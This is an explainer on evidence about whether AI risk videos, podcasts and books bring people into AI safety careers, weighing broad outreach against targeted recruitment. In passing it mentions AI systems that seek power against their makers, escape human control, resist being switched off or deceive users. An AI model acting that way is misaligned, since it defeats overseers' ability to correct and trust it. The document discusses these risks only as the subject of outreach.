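# Evidence on popular AI risk media as a route into AI safety careers

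## AI risk media, safety careers and the steps between them

AI risk media are books, blogs, podcasts, videos and fiction that explain or debate severe dangers from artificial intelligence for people outside the field. These dangers include AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, people who use AI to kill on a large scale or seize a state, and a gradual loss of human influence over how societies run. An AI safety career is paid work aimed mainly at reducing these risks, in research, policy, operations or communication. Many people in these jobs credit a book or video with drawing them in, and philanthropic funders pay for AI risk media partly to attract more recruits. People in the field disagree about how much credit the media deserve.

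A typical piece of AI risk media is a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years and may escape human control. The YouTube channel AI in Context released the film in July 2025. 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, had counted 5.1 million views when it published its review of 2023 to mid-2025. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice through guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. Since early 2025 it has focused mainly on careers relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It wants its videos to cause career changes, but also to raise the standing of certain ideas and prompt other kinds of action, so a film may partly succeed even if it recruits nobody. Some AI risk media are explicit appeals to change careers. A recent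 80,000 Hours post by Luisa Rodriguez, *It's still up to us in 2027*, has the subtitle "Spend 2027 working on AI safety".

One example of a safety career is managing London operations for MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers through a fellowship under experienced mentors. The job counts as a safety career because its purpose is to keep safety research running. The woman who holds it came from legal and sales operations. According to her biography on the MATS staff page, her path into AI safety began in 2022, when she read *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's book about the difficulty of getting machines to do what people intend.

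Whether a job counts as an AI safety career depends on the purpose of the work, whoever the employer is. At a large AI company, a researcher who tests whether a model deceives its users has an AI safety career, while a colleague who makes the next model more powerful does what people in the field call capabilities work. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for newcomers, says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well.

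### From first exposure to a job

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, divides the path to an AI safety career into stages: a person hears of the risks, comes to care enough to consider working on them full-time, gains the skills, and chooses a job. EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many AI safety workers have come from it.

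Dunja, an invented person, goes through the steps in order. She is 27 and tests software for an insurer. YouTube recommends the *AI 2027* film, and she watches it to the end. Over the next eight months she listens to about thirty podcast episodes and reads two books. She is now worried about AI but hasn't changed jobs. Many real people stop at this point. The overview attributes this partly to the media, which often leave interested viewers not knowing where to learn more or whom to ask for advice. It recommends that producers advertise the next step.

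A link under a video leads Dunja to BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety and defence against biological threats. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks, and Dunja takes hers in the evenings. For the first time, she talks to other people who share her worry and are thinking of leaving their jobs over it. According to the overview, meeting such people, along with conferences and retreats, plays a large part in moving people from interest to intention.

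Next Dunja applies to MATS, which turns her down. Rejection is normal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an unpublished count according to which many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She does an unpaid research project with a mentor, applies again and gets in. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks and provides a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. A little over two years after the film, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour offers her a job. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* recommends much the same order to newcomers: an introductory course, applications to the competitive paid fellowships, then the easier unpaid programmes.

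Few people take such a direct route. One research manager at MATS found AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate. He left the doctorate in early 2018 to become a software engineer and began moving into AI safety in 2024 by taking a course. Jim Chapman, the head of operations at MATS, became interested through conversations with his son.

Other people take the steps in nearly the reverse order. One commenter on the overview, a mid-career employee of a grantmaking body, had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but got serious about it only after seeing a well-paid vacancy on LinkedIn. An old classmate who worked at the hiring organization sent encouragement and links to career advice. After the application failed, the commenter worked through the links and took a BlueDot course. The commenter thought there was very little chance they would have done any of this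 without the classmate.

Universities are another way in, though diagrams of the route tend to leave them out. A commenter on *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* objects that most AI safety researchers do their first research with a professor, on some other subject, and then take a research master's degree or a doctorate. The overview concedes that "pipeline" is an imperfect metaphor and an uncomfortable one to apply to people. The word also suggests that everyone who enters has the same destination, when some of Dunja's fellow viewers will write to a politician, some will argue with the film, and most will do nothing.

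### Who pays and who counts

The vacancy on LinkedIn was at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It says it began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One of its teams funds capacity-building, which is work that increases the number and skill of people in a field. Asya Bergal, a member of that team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She names MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours among its grantees.

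These organisations also publish many of the figures on who enters AI safety and why. They have a stake in the results, as when 80,000 Hours reports on its own videos or Coefficient Giving surveys people about what shaped their careers. The figures are still worth using, since hardly anyone else has collected any, but favourable ones are weaker evidence than they would be from an independent source.

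*EA Survey 2024*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is a second source of numbers. It is one round of an annual questionnaire for people in effective altruism. Many respondents work on poverty or animal welfare, and many work on neither, so its percentages describe a different population from the people who hold AI safety jobs.

### What it means to say that a video brought someone in

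The sentence "the film brought Dunja into AI safety" can mean several things. The film may have been her first exposure, where she first heard of the ideas. It may also have been an influence, a source that she says mattered to her career, whether or not it came first. If an interviewer asked Dunja about her influences, she might well leave out the film and name a podcast and the person who led her course discussions. A person has only one first exposure but can name several influences, so the percentages in a survey of influences usually add up to far more than 100.

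What matters most to a funder is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the source. If a colleague would have sent Dunja a newspaper article on the same subject four months later, with the same result, the film gained the field four months of her work. If she would otherwise have tested software until she retired, the film gained the field her whole career in safety. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the film, so an estimate has to rest on Dunja's own guess or on a comparison with similar people who never saw it.

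Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how much these meanings can differ. Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use them. According to a summary in Bergal's essay, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, in his first week at university in 2015. He joined MATS, a fellowship, in 2023, and is quoted in a MATS recruitment notice as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The book was probably an influence on him, and perhaps his first exposure to AI risk, but his counterfactual claim is about MATS and covers only the founding of Apollo. Without MATS, he might still have worked on AI safety somewhere else.

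80,000 Hours has tried to measure the counterfactual effect of its service that sends employers lists of candidates. For the first part of 2025, it reported 15 cases in which its search led someone to take a role that would otherwise probably have stayed empty. In each case, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by another route. This test is stricter than asking people what influenced them, but it provides better evidence about the vacancy than about the candidate, who might soon have found a different safety job.

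A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a later one, so it is only meaningful if both stages are specified. BlueDot Impact's claim that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months covers people who finished a course, and doesn't show how many viewers of a film ever start one. Producers also often measure audiences in time instead of people. In 2024 the 80,000 Hours podcast had over 370,000 engagement hours (an engagement hour is one hour that one person spends reading, watching or listening), which the organisation compares to about 43 people listening round the clock all year. The same total could come from a few thousand regular listeners or from a far larger number who stopped after ten minutes, so it can't be used as the starting number for a conversion rate.

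### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Surveys of people in the field can measure the share of workers who watched a channel. A funder deciding whether to pay for more videos wants to know the share of viewers who become workers. These two shares can differ by a factor of hundreds. As an invented example, suppose the field has 2,000 workers, a video channel has had a million viewers, and a series of workshops has had 500 participants.

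| Invented figures | Video channel | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| AI safety workers among them | 600 | 100 |
| Share of all 2,000 workers | 30% | 5% |
| Share of people reached who are workers | 0.06% | 20% |
| Cost | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per worker among those reached | $2,500 | $5,000 |

A survey of workers would make the channel look six times as important as the workshops. A follow-up of audiences would make the workshops look more than three hundred times as effective. Both would be accurate. The link between the two shares is a multiplication:

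share of viewers who are workers = share of workers who watched × (number of workers ÷ number of viewers)

For the channel this gives 30% × (2,000 ÷ 1,000,000), or 0.06%. The ratio in brackets is tiny because the field is much smaller than the audience, and no survey of workers measures the number of viewers. A popular channel can therefore appear in many career stories even though almost none of its viewers change career.

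The channel can still be good value despite its tiny conversion rate. On these figures it costs half as much per worker as the workshops, because reaching one more viewer costs so little. But some of the 600 workers already had their jobs when they began watching, and others would have entered the field anyway. Suppose that one or the other is true of nine in ten of the channel's workers and half of the workshops'. The channel then accounts for 60 extra workers at $25,000 each and the workshops for 50 at $10,000 each, which makes the workshops cheaper per extra worker. The ranking therefore depends on the counterfactual effect, which can't be measured by counting workers. The calculation also treats all recruits as equally useful, which few people in the field believe.

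### Three views of recruitment

One view is that broad outreach, communication to a large public without selecting who receives it, builds the AI safety field. 80,000 Hours reasoned this way when it took its career guide to bookshops in May 2026, citing surveys that suggest over 95% of college graduates have never heard of the organisation. The talent-pipeline overview similarly suggests that books and news articles might reach mid-career professionals, whom student societies cannot reach. Its author also wants the public to vote with AI risks in mind and clever critics to find the mistakes in the arguments about them.

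Advocates of targeted recruitment think the field grows better when recruiters find and persuade selected people through university groups, fellowships, workshops or direct approaches. Their case depends on large differences in impact between researchers. According to the overview, most of the impact in technical research comes from the top few percentiles, and it is unclear how much one more researcher of median ability adds. If that is right, choosing whom to recruit has a large advantage over attracting whoever happens to be watching.

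The third view is that recruitment by either route may also speed up the development of AI. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will be the most powerful technology in history may decide to help build it. In the discussion under Bergal's essay, one commenter suggests that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a product of earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. The commenter argues that if those companies are counted, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replies that anyone who counts the companies against capacity-building must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them.

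## The case for reaching a broad public

Supporters of broad outreach seldom set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from what they write about their own work and each other's, it has four premises:

1. Able people live in many countries and work in many professions, and no recruiter knows where to find them all.
2. Books, podcasts and videos reach people whom personal networks miss.
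3. Once a work exists, it can serve any number of people at little extra cost.
4. Some of the people it reaches go on to act.

If all four hold, a funder who pays only for university groups and workshops misses recruits who could be reached cheaply through a film. Supporters also expect benefits beyond recruitment. The 80,000 Hours videos, for example, are also meant to raise the status of the ideas and prompt other kinds of action.

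### People whom recruiters miss

Dunja, the software tester, is the kind of person the first premise describes. She has left university, knows nobody in the field, and has nothing on her CV that would lead a headhunter to her. Some real people began in a similar position. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. According to a summary in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he did not know that anyone was working on the problem. His colleague Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university by searching online for career advice.

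Both then went to universities where recruiters were already active, Nadeau to Harvard and Brewer to Oxford. Both give much of the credit for what followed to people they met there. Bergal chose the people in her essay, and nearly all of them passed through such networks, so we can't tell from their stories how many able people the networks missed. The first premise is hard to deny, but its importance depends on how many able people are outside the places where recruiters already look, and nobody has counted them.

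On the second premise, Chana Messinger, who runs the 80,000 Hours video programme, compares its viewers with readers of the 80,000 Hours website in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). She thinks viewers are much less selected for being in the target audience and probably less engaged, but less likely to have found 80,000 Hours another way. Weighing these differences, she estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour of reading. The range is wide partly because her team, she says, lacks good data on who is watching.

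Messinger has weak evidence that the *AI 2027* film reached people who didn't already know 80,000 Hours. The organisation announced the film to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and many of the first viewers came from that list. Later, a larger share of the people YouTube showed the film to clicked on it, which she reads as a sign that the later audience liked it even more. But her team was trying out new titles and thumbnails at the same time, and better ones would also have raised the share.

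Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast *The Inside View* and posts interview clips on TikTok, reports that 88% of his TikTok audience is over 25 and 61% is over 35. Student groups would miss most of these people. He gives the figures in the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025), which tries to rank video channels by what they achieve per dollar. The figures are self-reported and cover one creator's audience, and they don't show how many of these viewers could do AI safety work or would want to.

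Other commenters doubt that established channels reach many new people. Matt Brooks thinks that anyone who watches a half-hour video about AI safety has usually accepted the idea already and wants to keep up with it. Trazzi himself has the impression that regular viewers subscribe to all the channels, which would mean that the same people are counted many times. Michael Dickens proposes a rough correction that counts only the views above a channel's usual number as new people. If a channel's videos usually get 10,000 views and one gets 100,000, only the extra 90,000 count. By that rule, a breakout film is good evidence for the second premise, while another episode of a podcast with a loyal audience is hardly any evidence.

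### The price of one more viewer

The third premise is clearly true of copying. A workshop for twice as many people needs about twice as many beds, meals and tutors, while a film costs the same to make whether a thousand or a million people watch it.

Attention is harder to get. 80,000 Hours expected its first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it got millions, which shows that even a film's makers can badly misjudge the size of its audience. Austin expects a few works to account for most of the reach. A funder therefore has to pay for many films in the hope of one hit, and the cost per viewer should include the films that fail.

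Buying an audience is more predictable, but 80,000 Hours cut back its social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in 2025 after an internal analysis found that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. It continued to seek a broad audience by moving towards material that people find without advertising, starting with video.

A film's low cost may also make it less persuasive. Aric Floyd, who presents the *AI 2027* film, came into the field partly through a 2022 workshop. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls that the organisers spent an "absurd" amount on each person, which he took as a sign that it was worth his while, specifically, to think about AI risk. Viewers would not get that impression from a film that cost about two cents a view.

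### Long videos and short clips

Makers of long videos defend the fourth premise, but mainly for their own kind of work. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, decided not to make short clips because he thinks their makers have very little influence over their audiences. He writes under Abramovitch and Austin that these makers struggle to get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, "let alone join a protest", whereas podcasters and makers of long videos can get their audiences to do all three. Abramovitch agrees, and asks when anyone last took action because of a video under a minute long. He expects more action from a ten-minute video, more again from a 100-minute podcast, and most from a book that takes a thousand minutes to read.

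Spartz treats what advertisers pay as a measure of influence, because advertisers care about results. He says that a long video earns roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube advertising and five to ten times as much from a sponsor, and that a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less from either source.

This evidence is useful because it comes from people with no stake in AI safety, but it supports less than Spartz wants it to. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his ten-minute video about $4, so the shorter one earned more than twice as much per minute of running time. He attributes the difference in earnings per view to the number of advertisements YouTube fits in. Clips are also far shorter than the videos he compares them with. A 20-minute video is about 27 times as long as a 45-second clip, so a clip that earns 10 to 100 times less per view could earn either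 more or less per minute. Viewers' willingness to buy headphones on a presenter's advice also may not extend to changing careers.

Abramovitch and Austin rank channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. They multiply a video's views by its length and the share people watch, then by three ratings: how valuable the audience is, how well the message comes across, and how closely it matches what the evaluator wants said. A person's first minute of watching counts the same as their hundredth. They found that long podcasts and short clips did worse per dollar than well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, though Abramovitch later called this a very weak claim.

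Jeff Kaufman objected that the poor showing of short clips follows from the choice of measure. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour in depth. Abramovitch replied that he might too, but that he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewers over the 100 million. Dickens thinks the value of a view grows much more slowly, perhaps with the logarithm of the minutes watched. The three positions imply very different exchange rates:

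| How the value of watching grows | Hour-long viewers worth as much as 100 million two-minute viewers |
|---|---|
| In proportion to minutes, as in the ranking | 3.3 million |
| Abramovitch's own judgement | 4 to 6 million |
| With the logarithm of minutes, as Dickens suggests | about 17 million |

Dickens also re-ranked ten channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as AI in Context in second place. When Dickens used the geometric mean of views and minutes instead, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth, although Trazzi says the minutes for his clips should be about ten times higher. The order of the channels thus depends on how quickly extra minutes lose their value, which nobody has measured.

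A direct test would be to follow viewers of both kinds of video and record what they did next. Even then, the comparison would unfairly favor long videos, because someone who chooses to watch an hour on AI risk is probably already more interested than most.

Defenders of clips mostly accept that clips don't make people act. Brooks says that "basically no one takes action from any video", even good half-hour ones. He values clips because they lead the platform to show viewers similar videos and make the idea familiar when it next comes up. About 11,000 people followed Trazzi's account after his most-watched clip, which is under 1% of its 1.4 million views. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that people idly scrolling engage properly with much of what they see.

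Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, builds on a distinction of Austin's to separate formats by purpose. Clips introduce people to the subject, videos built around a request get them to act, and technical podcasts inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi thinks people need to encounter the arguments several times, and cites his own experience with the *AI 2027* scenario. He heard a podcast interview about it, read the text, watched two films, and finally cut interviews with one of its authors into clips. This is more plausible than the idea that one long video persuades people, but it makes credit harder to assign.

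### What the media do besides recruiting

Some supporters think the argument so far takes too narrow a view of whom the field needs. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* points out that much recruiting effort now goes into finding policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers, recruiters and communicators. Media producers face one of these shortages themselves, and Messinger says scriptwriting is the main thing that stops her team from making more videos. Machine-learning researchers cluster in certain university departments and companies, but a good office manager or scriptwriter could be working in almost any industry. Broad outreach has a better chance of finding such people, like the MATS operations manager whose path into the field began with *The Alignment Problem*. The advantage is smaller for jobs that an outsider would take for ordinary reasons,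 since employers can advertise those.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, makes a more radical argument in the discussion of Bergal's essay. He says that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake, and what might reduce the risk. He also sees value in building tools that help governments, companies and politicians coordinate. Habryka thinks most current alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) is useless, but he says the same of most work in any field and doesn't base his argument on that.

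If Habryka is right, counting recruits understates the value of AI risk media. Suppose a civil servant watches a film, understands for the first time why an AI system might resist being switched off, and stays in her job. A recruiter would count this as a failure, even though the film directly achieved what Habryka thinks most safety workers achieve only indirectly. His view also weakens the argument for concentrating on a few exceptional researchers, because explaining the situation to a whole society takes many people with different contacts.

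Habryka's claim is a judgement based on long experience, not measurement, and his own organisation publishes writing for the public. He favours work that puts people in a position to help others make sense of AI and that keeps their beliefs accurate, so a large audience has little value if it comes away with a false picture. The complaints Messinger lists about the *AI 2027* film include that it was too speculative and that it told a story without making an argument. These might be minor faults to a producer who only wanted recruits, but on Habryka's view they concern the film's main purpose.

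### Awareness and action

The most common objection is that awareness doesn't necessarily lead to action. In January 2026 a commenter called Stien, who works on animal advocacy, raised this with Messinger. She admired the films but wrote that reaching so many viewers "does not equal changing the path we're on", and asked what the team was evaluating for. She added that her own movement has many documentaries but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger replied that she was basically right and that the team didn't yet know how much impact it was having.

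One argument for reaching a broad public is that doing so can at least be shown to change minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, surveyed people before and after they saw its material. Its founder reports in the discussion under Abramovitch and Austin that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. He estimates that about 1.8 million people have changed their minds in total. The percentage is more useful than the total because the people surveyed had seen the material. The total relies mostly on circulation figures, which he admits may be high, and many people who buy a newspaper never see a given article. Neither number measures what people did afterwards.

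Another answer is that people take time to act. Abramovitch thinks people often need one to three years with the ideas of effective altruism before they make a big career change. If so, a producer who looks for career changes a month after a film's release will find almost none, even if the film eventually leads to some. This is a fair point, but it can also be used to defend any film until somebody has followed its viewers for several years.

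Supporters' best answer is a case where viewers did act. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video about emailing elected representatives with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI, which takes about 17 seconds to use. According to Trazzi, the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with the channel Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes from talking to both groups that it produced far fewer emails. He attributes the difference to the Siliconversations video being entirely about sending the email, with no general account of AI risk competing for attention.

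The case shows that some viewers do act on a video. It is much weaker evidence about careers, since an email takes 17 seconds and a move into AI safety can take years of training and mean giving up a salary. The comparison also suggests that producers get viewers to act by asking for one easy thing, whereas a career change is hard and differs from viewer to viewer. Messinger wants her audience to do something with what they have learned, but at the end of 2025 her team still wasn't sure what to ask of them.

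## The case for targeted recruitment

A recruiter who knows someone can make a far more specific request than a filmmaker can. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that in his first year at Harvard he joined a small group that met weekly to talk about catastrophic risk. Students in the group singled him out and, he recalls, "made sure to bump me to apply to things", including a research bootcamp where he met people working in the field. Wu thinks he would have been much less likely to go without the students' encouragement.

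Advocates of targeted recruitment want the field to put its money and time into this kind of attention. Their reasons come down to four claims:

1. A few people produce most of the research that matters.
2. Those people cluster in places that recruiters can find, such as leading universities and machine-learning laboratories.
3. Interested people usually decide to change career after personal contact with someone in the field.
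4. Messages for a mass audience lose accuracy, and can put off the people the field most wants.

The first three claims make targeted recruitment a better use of money than a film. The fourth adds that a film may do harm.

### How concentrated talent is

If five researchers in a hundred produce half of the valuable work, each of them produces as much as 19 of the others. A recruiter who could identify those five in advance should spend nearly the whole budget on them. The talent-pipeline overview assumes roughly this distribution for technical research, as a matter of judgement.

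In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) surveyed the 25 attendees of a 2024 meeting of senior people from organisations that build effective altruism and related fields. They asked how much money would make up for hiring the second choice for a job instead of the first. The average answer was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. To make up for leaving the post empty, attendees wanted $272,000 and $1.45 million. On these averages, the second choice is worth a little over two-thirds as much as the first, which is a real difference but far smaller than 19 to 1. Finalists for the same job have already passed the same tests, though, so they differ less than people picked at random. The answers were also hasty, since attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and one of them, Jessica McCurdy, commented that she and many others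 found it very hard.

The same attendees doubted that a person's university or profession predicts much about their future impact. Assuming equal commitment, they rated the value of recruits from various groups relative to the median attendee of EA Global, a conference for people already acting on EA ideas. Doctoral students in the top three machine-learning programmes and professors at top-20 universities received the highest median rating, 3 times the value of that attendee. The median rating for undergraduates at elite universities was close to 1. A sizeable minority gave the doctoral students and professors 10 or more. Advocates can also answer that a good recruiter chooses individuals within a university, after reading their code or talking to them for an hour, and that group averages miss the benefit of this selection.

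Universities, an obvious place to recruit, still had many people left to reach. *AI safety university groups* reports that most students, even those interested in AI, had not heard of AI safety. Its author knew of only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, and put the number at about 30 in November 2022.

### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal starts with a researcher who can either do a little more research or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of the friend's career. Persuading the friend probably does more good, because it adds a second career to the researcher's own.

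As an invented example, suppose the researcher and her friend each have 40 working years left. She spends one year recruiting her friend, who then trains for a year. Together they do 39 + 38 = 77 years of research, 1.9 times the 40 she would have done alone. She gives up one year of research for a chance to add 38, so recruiting increases the expected total if her chance of success is above 1 in 38. If her friend would have entered the field two years later anyway, her year of recruiting adds only two years of the friend's research.

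Bergal says the argument depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easily she can persuade people as talented as herself. On the first, Bergal thinks many people whom larger safety organisations are only just willing to hire could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good there, but she admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, told her he doesn't know how many of these hires have the ability, but that those who do should seriously consider it. On the second, she relies on career stories like Wu's and on Coefficient Giving's surveys, in which most respondents credited something her team was funding.

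Short timelines weaken the argument. A commenter who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 guesses that half of the people who enter AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability, and would already put less effort into early-stage recruitment. If only five useful years remain, the researcher in the example has four left after her year of recruiting and her friend has three after training. Together they do seven years of work instead of five, and she now needs a 1 in 3 chance of success to break even. Bergal answers that newcomers often do useful work within a year, some while still at university. If both are right about the timing, recruiters should favour people who already have most of the skills.

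The same multiplier applies to films, since a film that brings in one researcher also adds a career. To favour workshops over films, Bergal also needs a claim about how reliably each brings in researchers.

### Programmes need not be exceptional

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argues that content has to be exceptionally good to have much effect, whereas programmes and events don't. She writes that a few books, blogs and videos have been extremely influential, but that most people who produce content should expect little reach. An ordinary retreat or course can still change careers, so running one is a good bet for a wider range of people. She thinks this is partly because newcomers meet professionals there, ideally one to one. She also speculates that events make people seriously consider a new career when they had previously been reading about the subject online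 in a detached way.

This is good advice for someone choosing a project, but it is less useful to a funder, who can back many films and should care about their average return. Bergal's experience also comes largely from programmes that applied to a grantmaker and passed its review, so the ordinary programmes she has in mind may be better than most. She also supports media work, and the first item on her list of projects she would like to see is more high-quality writing and video about AI risk, especially work that might reach new audiences.

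Neel Nanda's account is one of the clearest cases of personal contact turning interest into a decision. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel about clear thinking, and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism. As a student at Cambridge, he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which left him thinking that he had been too perfectionist and could explore the field without committing his life to it. The adviser also put him in touch with people working in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to approach. After a year of internships he took a job at Anthropic. The call got him to act on an idea he first got from the novel, so his story supports the third claim but doesn't show that the field could do without the novel.

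### More applicants than jobs

Selecting people early also matters if the field can't employ most of those who want to join. Around 2022 a university organiser argued on the EA Forum against turning general student groups into AI safety groups. About a hundred people had recently applied for each technical research post at Anthropic and Redwood Research. The organiser doubted that anyone could sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members would find jobs, and thought student clubs spent too much time on activities that don't prepare people for those jobs. The organiser recommended recruiting for specific roles, sending students to a shared online course and running skills workshops for several universities at once.

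Other organisers questioned the figure. The job advertisements had listed hardly any firm requirements, so many applicants may have had little chance from the start. General AI clubs also survive at many universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Another weakness is that the ratio counts applications rather than people, so someone who applies to ten organisations is counted ten times. It also leaves out club members who go into policy.

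One attendee of the 2023 forum had the same worry about untargeted outreach in general, because the field might not have enough openings for many new people. The worry is more serious for clubs and courses than for films. Dunja spent 34 minutes on the *AI 2027* film, but a student who spends two years of evenings on a club and then finds no job has lost much more. A film does this kind of harm only if it leads large numbers of viewers to compete for the same jobs.

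### Accuracy and the costs of a mass following

The fourth claim has the least evidence. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal lists ways recruitment can do harm, including misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and giving power to people who make the field worse. She gives no examples of the first two, and believes the benefits of this work have substantially outweighed the harm.

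According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, it helps in conversations with researchers to explain rather than try to convince, welcome questions and criticism, and share existing papers. A film can explain, and its description can link to papers, but it can't respond to questions or criticism. A sceptical engineer who notices a mistake may therefore conclude that the whole field is careless.

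Recruiters can put people off too. A commenter on Bergal's essay has met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, experience or interests. Much targeted recruitment has also run through effective altruism (EA). When Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, most agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to help with AI safety should drop the brand. Respondents were evenly split on whether people outside EA who do important safety work view it favourably. The accuracy argument therefore favours careful conversation over mass media, but some recruiters may do no better than some films.

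Some people also fear that a mass following would make the field worse at deciding what to do. A LessWrong commenter argued that ideas which spread easily attract people who understand them poorly, and wrote that "we don't need a million footsoldiers". The commenter thought crowds of such supporters would make good collective decisions harder and help opportunists get grants for useless projects. Another commenter replied that supporters give money and vote, and that publicity might reach a gifted young person who would otherwise never hear of the problem. The first agreed about young people, but saw this mainly as a reason to approach promising ones directly. On money and votes, the first commenter answered that the field already had billionaires and had little to ask of politicians.

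The answer about politicians is out of date because ControlAI now has a specific request that viewers can send to their representatives. The fear about decisions is more plausible, but it applies only to people who help make them. Someone who watches a film and returns to an unrelated job doesn't review grant applications or set a research agenda. Many poorly informed applicants, forum members and founders, however, could do the damage the commenter describes.

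### Whom the leaders wanted to reach

Two surveys connected with the Meta Coordination Forum asked which groups deserved more outreach. For the 2023 forum, Justen and colleagues wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood, and 19 replied. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Respondents who worked on governance put current policymakers second. A majority wanted separate AI safety and EA student groups at the top 20 universities, but respondents were unsure about extending this to the top 100.

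Justen and colleagues warn that the answers reflect the views of experts well known to experienced CEA staff. A reader added that people can want more outreach to a group without planning to hire from it. A security engineer might leave her job because of the ranking, even though the organisations might have only a few suitable posts between them.

In 2024, Moss and Sleegers asked the 25 attendees to compare excellent outreach to various groups with excellent outreach to undergraduates at top-20 universities. The question covered effective altruism and its causes in general, so the answers are only partly about AI.

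| Group | Median value of outreach (top-20 undergraduates = 1) |
|---|---|
| Very wealthy people | 7.5 |
| Sympathetic media | 5.5 |
| Current policymakers | 5 |
| Various student and academic groups | 1.5 to 2 |

CEA had invited some attendees because they worked in communications and fundraising, which may have raised the first two figures. Even so, attendees thought outreach to several other groups was worth much more than outreach to students, which counts against equating targeted recruitment with student groups. One of those other groups, the media, matters largely because it reaches the public.

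The same people also wanted a much larger audience. Effective altruism's main websites had received an estimated 19 million visitors ever, and the median attendee thought that another 20 million in 2025 would be ideal. Attendees also estimated how many people would have to learn about EA in some depth, for example from a long article, to be worth as much as 1,000 highly engaged new members, assuming that none of the readers would ever become highly engaged. The median answer was a million, or 1,000 readers for each new member, although Moss and Sleegers give the ratio as 10,000 to 1. Taken literally, the median answer means that an article with a million careful readers is worth 1,000 recruits even if it recruits nobody. Individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the figure is weak evidence, but it does show that people can value a small core very highly and still want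 a mass audience.

### Searching widely

Concentrated talent is also a reason to recruit widely, because the more a few people matter, the more the field loses by overlooking one of them. In the example of the hundred researchers, five of whom produce half the output, suppose that recruiters' networks contain only three of the five. However well the recruiters choose within those networks, they miss two people who would have produced a fifth of the field's work. Concentration favours targeted recruitment only if recruiters can predict who the best people will be and where they are. In the discussion of student groups, one commenter could immediately name three leaders in AI safety who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree.

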